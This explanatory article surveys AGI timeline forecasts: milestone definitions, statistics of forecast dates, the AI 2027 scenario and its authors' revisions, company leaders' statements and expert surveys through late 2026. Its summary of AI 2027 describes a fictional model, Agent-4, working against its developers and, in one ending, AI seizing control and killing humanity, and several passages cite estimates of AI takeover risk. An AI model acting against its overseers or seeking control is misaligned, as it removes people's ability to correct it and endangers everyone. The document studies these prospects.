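# AGI timelines: the forecasts for 2027 and 2035 and the reasoning behind them

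## What a forecast date for AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, at or above human level. Forecasts of when it will arrive, usually called timelines, run from 2027 through the mid-2030s to the middle of the century. Part of this spread comes from disagreement about how fast the technology is moving. Much of the rest comes from people using "AGI" for several different events, or quoting different points of the same forecast. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, call AGI "a family of related concepts". They add that people in the same organisations reach very different conclusions from the same data, so agreeing on definitions will not remove all the disagreement.

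The systems behind the forecasts are large AI models, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and computers adjust the numbers after every error to make later predictions slightly better. In the second stage, the model attempts questions and tasks, people or automatic checkers score the attempts, and computers adjust the numbers to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

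Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and researchers measure it in arithmetic operations. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of a fast route to superhuman AI, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ operations and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as many. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. An AI agent is a model that can use tools such as a browser, an email account or a debit card. It repeatedly takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next step until it finishes the job or gets stuck.

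### One test case for the milestones

If an AI can prove famous theorems but cannot run a small shop unaided, is it AGI? That roughly describes the leading models of late 2026, which are far better at mathematics than at running a shop.

The evidence on shopkeeping comes mostly from Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of businesses. In April 2026 it gave an agent built on Google's Gemini a budget of $21,000 and a café in Stockholm, with human baristas to do the physical work. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the agent set up the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained permits for outdoor seating. It then bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu. An Andon Labs staff member blamed the limited context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into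 account at once. When old orders dropped out of it, the agent lost its record of them. In November the café was still unprofitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. With only one café, it is impossible to tell whether the agent's management or the location was the problem.

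A broader trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, began on 30 November. Three leading models each founded five real businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The top-ranked model had an average loss of $89 and made no sales. Three days is a short time, and many human founders would also have lost money by then. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run a vending machine for a simulated year. A model can score well on a benchmark and still fail at the real job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes this criticism, calling the use of benchmarks to predict job automation fundamentally flawed, even when experts have built the test tasks to be realistic.

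Whether the theorem-prover counts as AGI depends on the milestone. The narrowest milestones in common use come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, which has mostly replaced the word AGI with more exact terms. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the group's plain-language test for coding, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives its current test for AI research. The two broadest milestones come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI researchers.

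| Milestone | Test | The theorem-prover that cannot run a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI for coding | Could qualify, since only coding counts |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would prefer the AI alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | Could qualify, since only AI research counts |
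| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Probably fails |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Fails |
| Full automation of all occupations | For every occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply | Fails |
| Superintelligence | The AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Probably fails, for the same reason as TED-AI |

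Human programmers could still be useful once an Automated Coder exists. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, distinguishes three thresholds for automating any line of work. At adequacy, machines can keep the work going without humans, however badly. At parity, removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would speed it up, as it now would in chess. Farming has not reached adequacy, because the tractors would stand still without people. The Automated Coder test is parity for software, and at parity people may still be much better than the AI at some parts of the job.

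The AI Futures Project has changed its definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which is judged on research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Its earlier work required the equivalent of a company's best researchers, sped up 30 times and 30 times as numerous. *AI Futures Model* (2025) drops both multipliers, so SAR dates from before and after the change refer to different events.

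The same work tests for TED-AI by asking whether the system could fully automate 95% of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. Managing a shop could fall in the other 5%, so failing at it does not strictly disqualify the theorem-prover. The likely cause of the failure is stronger evidence against it, because an agent that loses track of last month's orders will struggle in any job that runs for months, as many remote jobs do. The work defines superintelligence as a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional.

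HLMI and full automation of occupations include physical work, such as making sandwiches, as well as desk work, such as ordering the bread. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore only those aspects of work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. An occupation is a set of tasks, so logically the two milestones nearly coincide, yet respondents dated full automation of occupations decades later than HLMI. Sarma and colleagues use a weaker definition of HLMI found in older surveys: machines that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. The milestones in the table may not be reached in order. A superintelligence that exists only in data centres could meet its definition before anyone has built a robot that can clean a coffee machine, which HLMI would require.

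The companies use looser language. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition Cotra quotes in a January 2026 issue of Planned Obsolescence. Whether a system qualifies depends on how much work counts as "most". Cotra wrote that Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, did not meet this definition; for example, it could not run a vending machine profitably. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", which it describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this as abilities an observer could check, namely automating virtually all AI research, most remote scientific work at any given company, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. The theorem-prover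 has Nobel-level mathematical ability but would fail the last of these tests, for much the same reason that it probably does not qualify as TED-AI.

These distinctions matter most when the expected wait is short. Cotra estimates that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait.

### Three dates for one technology

Even when forecasters agree on the milestone, a date can refer to any of three moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products and workflows, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states.

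The first moment will probably happen inside the company that builds the system, where outsiders cannot see it. Redwood Research points out that if a company holds back its strongest model, the public may not be able to tell promptly whether a forecast came true. The second moment depends on price, regulation and the developer's choices, and the third depends on what everyone else does.

Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues compare these cases to warn against assuming that old lags will hold for AI. Software does spread faster than wiring, but ChatGPT's growth shows only how quickly use can follow release. The electricity figure measures how long use took to change output, which was slow because owners had to rebuild their plants and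 ways of working around the new motors. AI could therefore come into wide use soon after release and still be slow to change output.

This is why a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", but they note that some may have answered about adoption anyway, which is one possible reason for the late dates given for full automation.

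Some forecasters deliberately combine the stages in one milestone. Cotra's preferred milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, chips, power plants and robots that could keep running and multiplying if every human died. That requires both the capability and enough robots already in place. Cotra accepts the combination because AI companies and chipmakers have strong reasons to automate their own work quickly, and doubts that adoption within that industry would lag capability by more than a couple of years. Other businesses, such as a café owner's suppliers, don't face the same pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other events that people count down to, including the moment when human decisions can no longer change the course of events, a visible takeover by AI, and human extinction.

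### Median, mode and mean

A single year is also a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. A full timeline is a probability distribution, which spreads the chance of AGI's arrival over all future years. Forecasters commonly summarize it with one of three numbers. The mode is the most likely date. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability.

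For a symmetrical bell curve the three coincide. Timelines are rarely symmetrical, because a milestone that has not happened yet cannot arrive in the past but can arrive very late. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, has that lopsided shape. Take one that starts in April 2025, with a median wait of m = 5 years and a spread of σ = 0.8. The spread works by multiplication. Since e^0.8 is about 2.2, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the wait falls between 5 ÷ 2.2 and 5 × 2.2 years, which means between mid-2027 and mid-2036. The summary dates follow from standard formulas:

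- Mode: m × e^(−σ²) = 5 × 0.53 ≈ 2.6 years, or late 2027.
- Median: m = 5 years, or early 2030.
- Mean: m × e^(σ²/2) = 5 × 1.38 ≈ 6.9 years, or early 2032.

The chance of arrival within t years is Φ(ln(t/m)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives about a 23% chance by the end of 2027 (t = 2.75) and about 83% by the end of 2035 (t = 10.75). Someone with these beliefs could therefore consistently say both that 2027 is the most likely year and that the milestone will very probably arrive by 2035. Even as the most likely year, 2027 has only about a 13% chance, and 2028 has almost exactly the same chance.

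The median also moves later as time passes without the milestone. If the milestone has not arrived by December 2026 and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the dates before then are ruled out and the median moves later by about five months.

Journalists have confused these different kinds of forecast date. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their modal year when they published it, and that their medians were somewhat later. When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported the difference as a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects to that comparison and introduces a further statistic, the date a model gives when every input is set to its median.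 The newspapers had used this date as the new figure, but it can differ noticeably from the median of thousands of simulated runs.

Real distributions can be far more lopsided than the example. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave full automation of coding a 10% chance by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Such a long tail makes the mean much later than the median, and if a forecaster allows any chance that the milestone never arrives, the distribution has no finite mean. This is a good reason to quote medians, preferably with the 10% and 90% dates.

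Company statements often don't even include a probability. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research notes that some of the company's phrasing suggests better than even odds, while some suggests only a substantial chance.

### If nobody slows down

Most timelines also depend on a condition that headlines leave out. Lifland and colleagues state their November 2026 forecasts on the assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the group's forecasters admitted that their published notes implied an allowance for slowdowns, though some of them had been assuming there would be none. Since then they have forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume, for HLMI, that science continues "without major negative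 disruption", but gave no such instruction for the question about occupations. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement continue roughly as they are now, but say that a technical plateau, tight credit or a public backlash could still disrupt them.

To estimate what will actually happen, a reader of a conditional forecast has to include the probability that its condition fails. Suppose the lognormal example, which gives 83% by the end of 2035, is conditional in this way, and the reader sees a 25% chance that governments or companies will hold development back until after that date. The chance of arrival by the end of 2035 is then 0.75 × 83%, or about 62%. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore differ by about twenty points because they disagree about how likely such a delay is.

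## The forecasts of 2027 and of the mid-2030s, and how they have moved

The year 2027 comes from a few forecasts, above all the *AI 2027* scenario and Anthropic's statements about powerful AI. The year 2035 is shorthand for a loose group of less famous forecasts that fall between about 2032 and 2040, for milestones ranging from agents that work reliably to full automation of the economy. Some of these forecasters switched to much earlier dates during 2026.

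### The scenario for 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever developer is ahead. Its rivals are three to nine months behind.

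- Mid-2025: Companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses. The agents bungle many tasks, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. Specialized coding and research agents get less attention but begin to transform those professions.
- Late 2025: OpenBrain is building the biggest data centres in the world. They are meant for models on the scale of Agent-1, which takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train, 200 times as many as GPT-4.
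- 2026: OpenBrain uses Agent-1 to speed up its own research, and AI starts to take some programmers' jobs.
- Early 2027: China steals the next model, Agent-2. By March OpenBrain has Agent-3, which automates coding.
- September 2027: Agent-4 outperforms human AI researchers, and progress accelerates again.
- October 2027: A leaked memo reveals evidence that Agent-4 is working against its developers. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

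The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and AI systems eventually take control and kill humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it takes Agent-4 out of use, and OpenBrain starts again with models that people can monitor more easily. In both, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence takes only months. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes this step as happening over the course of 2027.

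The story's events happen earlier than its writers' median forecasts because it uses 2027, the year they thought most likely. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organization, notes that even these unusually bullish writers expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in their story, which would have been the second half of 2028.

### The authors' revisions

By the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and his colleague Eli Lifland had moved their forecasts later. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was 2032. The dates moved partly because they had corrected their model. According to 80,000 Hours, the first version did not account for improvements in AI becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Including this effect added one to two years.

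In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reversed most of that delay, partly because new models were completing longer coding tasks than the forecasters had expected. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, and their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo also changed his view of what an Automated Coder must be able to do. He had assumed it would need to complete, 80% of the time, tasks that take a skilled person three years, but he cut this to one year after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. Some of the shift therefore came from his judgement about what the milestone requires, which is harder for an outsider to check than a measured trend.

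The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened the timelines only slightly. The medians for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, while Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070. They nearly agreed about the earliest plausible dates and disagreed mostly about what happens if coding turns out to be hard to automate fully.

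A much larger change followed on 10 November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Until then Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's new estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

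The main cause was a report from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%.

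Lifland's change is the most striking. In August his median for an Automated Coder was 2030, and by November he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, normally the harder milestone, in 2027. That is a shift of more than two years in under three months. The group published quickly because it thought the news was urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors but doubted they would change the main conclusion. Forecasts this sensitive to one report could move back quickly if later measurements do not support it.

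### Dates from company leaders

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years, meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), reports that in April he had called AGI very likely within five years, and in June he had said three to five years.

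Hassabis's estimate of the wait for AGI has shortened quickly, but his calendar dates have barely moved since the start of 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, he thought at that time that AGI was probably three to five years away, which meant 2028 to 2030. His October 2026 estimate of two to three years means late 2028 to late 2029, which is within the same range.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three years. In March 2025 the company forecast in writing that this would happen in late 2026 or early 2027, and Jack Clark, one of its founders, confirmed that September that this was still roughly Anthropic's view. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research listed checkable abilities and proposed that the forecast be judged wrong if AI obviously has none of them by the start of July 2027. In autumn 2025,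 Greenblatt gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

OpenAI's leaders have been less willing to name a year. In January 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI", a claim about method rather than timing. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Horne (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* that the company was not officially calling the model AGI, although Brockman personally thought "we're there".

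Journalists asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. It is difficult to test whether AGI has arrived under that description, whereas OpenAI's written definition refers to something observable.

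The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the annual State of AI Report and grades its predictions a year later. The last of his nine predictions in October 2026 was simply "AGI 2027". Benaich did not define AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on how the prediction could be graded. The prediction may already be true by Brockman's standard, but meeting the HLMI standard would require enormous progress in robotics within about a year.

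### The November forecasts

Several commentators shortened their timelines within days of the AI Futures Project. Paul Christiano helped invent the training of models on human feedback, later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In March 2026 he wrote that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. In November, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. He also thought the risk of an AI takeover during that year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

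Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, had changed his own forecast more. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, which put him among those forecasting the 2030s. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and finds 2027 plausible. By superintelligence he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is closer to TED-AI than to the stricter definition in the table of milestones.

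AI's success in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. Models had gone from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. He grants that they are much better at solving well-defined problems than at asking new questions or founding new fields. He argues that this matters less in AI research, because a company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and can find out by experiment.

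For a year and a half, Patel had argued that models lack basic learning abilities that people use in ordinary jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still thinks this limits the models' usefulness, and he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work. His new date therefore depends on automated research overcoming these weaknesses soon.

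Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, goes less far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks shorter timelines are justified but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also criticizes the timing of the change, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their faster internal progress for months.

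These forecasts are not independent, because the AI Futures Project, Patel and Mowshowitz were all responding at least partly to the METR report. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström then moved his forecast further after hearing Christiano, as he explains in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026). If METR's estimate is too high, several of these dates are probably too early.

### Who expects the 2030s or later

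The best-known longer forecast came from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In October 2025 he called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. That implies about 2035, but for working agents, a narrower milestone than most definitions of AGI. Two months later he tried the latest coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, treats this as a complete reversal. Karpathy certainly reversed his view of coding agents, but he did not replace his ten-year forecast with a new date for AGI.

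In autumn 2025, Greenblatt thought AI at least as capable as Anthropic's "powerful AI" was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten, which put his median before late 2035. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in January 2026 that he would be "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027, but that it began to look plausible in 2029 or 2030. By July he found 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible, but still saw a real chance that progress would take until the mid-2030s.

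Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has kept a later date through the November swing. His median for full automation is 2040, more than a decade after his chief executive expects AGI. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he explains that he doubts the "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI so efficiently that progress explodes even with a fixed supply of chips. He gives such a singularity a 10–20% chance of happening within three years.

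Erdil expects AI to keep improving. By the end of 2027, he expects it to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His disagreement with Kokotajlo, the other guest, is smaller than their headline dates suggest. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both accepted that this was not a huge difference.

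The table lists the main forecasts with the month in which each person made them.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that work | About a decade |
| Greenblatt | Autumn 2025 | Powerful AI or better | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Kokotajlo | Late 2025; April 2026; August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029; mid-2028; November 2027 |
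| Lifland | Late 2025; April 2026; August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median 2032; mid-2030; January 2030 |
| Wiblin | July 2026 | Fully automated AI research | Plausible in 2028, mid-2030s still possible |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Benaich | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR; TED-AI | SAR likely in 2027; TED-AI 35–65% before 2028 |
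| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matching top experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

### Why opinion swung back and forth

The early AGI dates forecast in 2025 followed the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies trained them on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result. Many researchers hoped that the skills would carry over to messier work, as skills from earlier training in following instructions had. 80,000 Hours describes how that hope faded during 2025, as the models became much better at mathematics but still could not reliably book a flight.

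There were also doubts about how much compute further progress would need. More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving models more time to reason about each question, which takes more compute, and the world did not have enough chips to repeat the increase. Training also looked inefficient, because a model might produce hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether its final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this method might yield one-millionth as much information per unit of compute as learning to predict text. By the end of the year, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus had moved their date for AGI from 2031 to 2033.

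Measured progress had not slowed, however. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks, rose two to three times as fast after September 2024 as before, and GPT-5 was in line with the trend despite its reputation as a disappointment. The pessimists mostly doubted that the gains could continue and that they were useful outside tests.

Claude Opus 4.5 changed many minds in December 2025, because programmers found they could leave it to work alone on substantial projects. Wiblin thinks more data and compute may simply have made errors at each step rarer. Small improvements in accuracy per step have large effects on long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, but at 99.9% per step that rises to 90%.

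Evidence in the first half of 2026 also weakened the argument about cost. Redwood Research found that, as AI took on longer software tasks, the cost of a successful attempt stayed at around 3% of what a human would charge. Customers were paying for the results, and Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $47 billion in May. Wiblin shortened his timelines by about a year, and thought this was typical of people who follow the field closely. He would have shortened them more if models had also become competent at messy work such as running a café.

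AI's results in mathematics did not much sway Wiblin. In July he said that the renaissance he had once expected AI to bring to the field had not arrived, "at least not yet". It arrived within months. He was also cautious about signs that Anthropic's progress was accelerating. The company's Claude Mythos had delivered about six months of progress in three, but over the next two months progress seemed to return to its old rate. Wiblin favored the explanation that Mythos was an unusually large model and had produced a one-off jump. He added that nobody should be especially shocked if the next release showed progress speeding up again. Four months later METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

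## What surveys, expert panels and prediction platforms say

Kokotajlo, Patel and Mowshowitz write about AI for a living and read one another's work. Surveys, expert panels and prediction platforms collect dates from hundreds or thousands of people, few of whom forecast AI full-time. The median dates range from 2027 to 2116, depending on the group and the milestone. Much of that range comes from how the organizers word their questions and combine the answers.

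### Two questions, 69 years apart

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Sarma and colleagues still cite the third survey, which Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023, in their 2026 review of the field. Grace's team contacted about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had recently published at one of six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 responded. Respondents were paid $50 for about 15 minutes of their time, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

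Half of the respondents, chosen at random, gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth, lopsided curve, to each person's three answers and then averaged everyone's curves year by year. The published median is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which may be a year that nobody gave.

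The average curve for HLMI, the milestone that covers every task, reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The curve for the full automation of all occupations reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap between their 50% dates is hard to justify. Chance is also an implausible explanation, because Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, 1,714 people answered the one about tasks and 774 the one about occupations, and a gap of more than sixty years had also appeared in 2016 and 2022.

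Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they describe several differences between the questions that could matter. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just looked for the hardest case will probably keep it in mind for the next answer, while someone who reads "every task" may not picture any particular task. Respondents may also have considered physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have estimated when automation would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible.

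The condition of undisrupted science applied only to HLMI, but it seems too small a difference to explain most of the gap, since respondents would have to expect disruptions lasting for decades. The search for the hardest case is a more likely explanation. Respondents' sense of "hardest" was also uncertain. They most often named computer and mathematical work, ahead of healthcare and management, but three years later AI has advanced furthest in that category.

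A subtler change in wording also had a large effect. One random sample of researchers was given probabilities and asked for years, and another sample of the same population was given years and asked for probabilities. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years in the first group and within 34 years in the second. The raw answers show the same pattern before any curve-fitting. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that the typical respondent in the first group put even odds at 20 years, while the typical respondent in the second gave HLMI only a 30% chance within 20 years. Grace and colleagues weighted the two groups equally because they had no evidence about which question produces more accurate forecasts.

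The results also depend on whether the mean or the median is used. Among respondents who gave a probability that all occupations would be automatable within 20 years, the mean was 12% and the median was 2%, because a minority gave much higher numbers than the rest. The gap is even larger for estimates of the number of years until there is a 50% chance of full automation. The median was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few people gave enormous numbers.

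Adamczewski reanalysed the survey by merging the questions about tasks and occupations and taking the median curve instead of the mean. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better way to combine the curves, so 2073 should not replace 2047 as the opinion of the field. The same set of answers can yield 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on how they are analysed. The median curve also hides large disagreements. For 2048, the middle half of researchers gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%.

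### A median with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, known as LEAP, as monthly surveys that track what experts and the general public believe about AI. The experts are a broader group than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, along with 58 superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

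The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that passes two tests:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
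- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition doesn't require robots, but an AI that excelled at mathematics and managed people badly would fail it. A footnote in the same publication instead describes the milestone as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. The panel's dates are for the 90th-percentile definition, so anyone who quotes them with the footnote's wording is applying them to a different milestone.

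The panellists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Then, assuming this would happen, they estimated the year. The median expert put the probability at 80%, and the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It is tempting to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the 2050 date leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 puts it back:

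- By 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%.
- By 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%.
- By 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%.

The unconditional median is the year in which the conditional chance reaches 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so if the chance rises evenly between those years, the median falls in 2057 or 2058. The calculation is approximate because the median probability and the median year may come from different experts. The superforecasters' figures similarly imply about a 40% chance by 2047.

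All these dates also refer to when most panellists agree that the technology exists, which could be well after it first does. The system would first have to go on sale at a price within the limit. Panellists would then need evidence from every desk job, including many that no benchmark covers, and sceptics would want more evidence than enthusiasts. Judging by agreement does give the institute a way to score forecasts of a milestone that no instrument can measure. Waiting for agreement could plausibly add a few years, but it is very unlikely to explain why these experts' median is some thirty years later than Hassabis's forecast.

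The panel's median is also oddly late compared with AI Impacts' survey. In 2023, AI researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. The panel's median in 2026 was about ten years later, even though HLMI includes all physical work and is therefore much harder to reach than the panel's version of AGI. The requirements of price and agreement may explain some of the gap. The panel's economists and policy researchers may also expect slower progress than people who build AI systems. Because the two medians come from different groups and concern different milestones, they don't show that experts have become more sceptical.

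In an earlier wave, the institute described several scenarios of AI progress by 2030, including a "rapid" one. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes the rapid scenario as AI that matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Panellists forecast what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match. Experts' average answer was 23%, which the institute's report presented as the probability of rapid progress, although the question was about the panel's future opinion.

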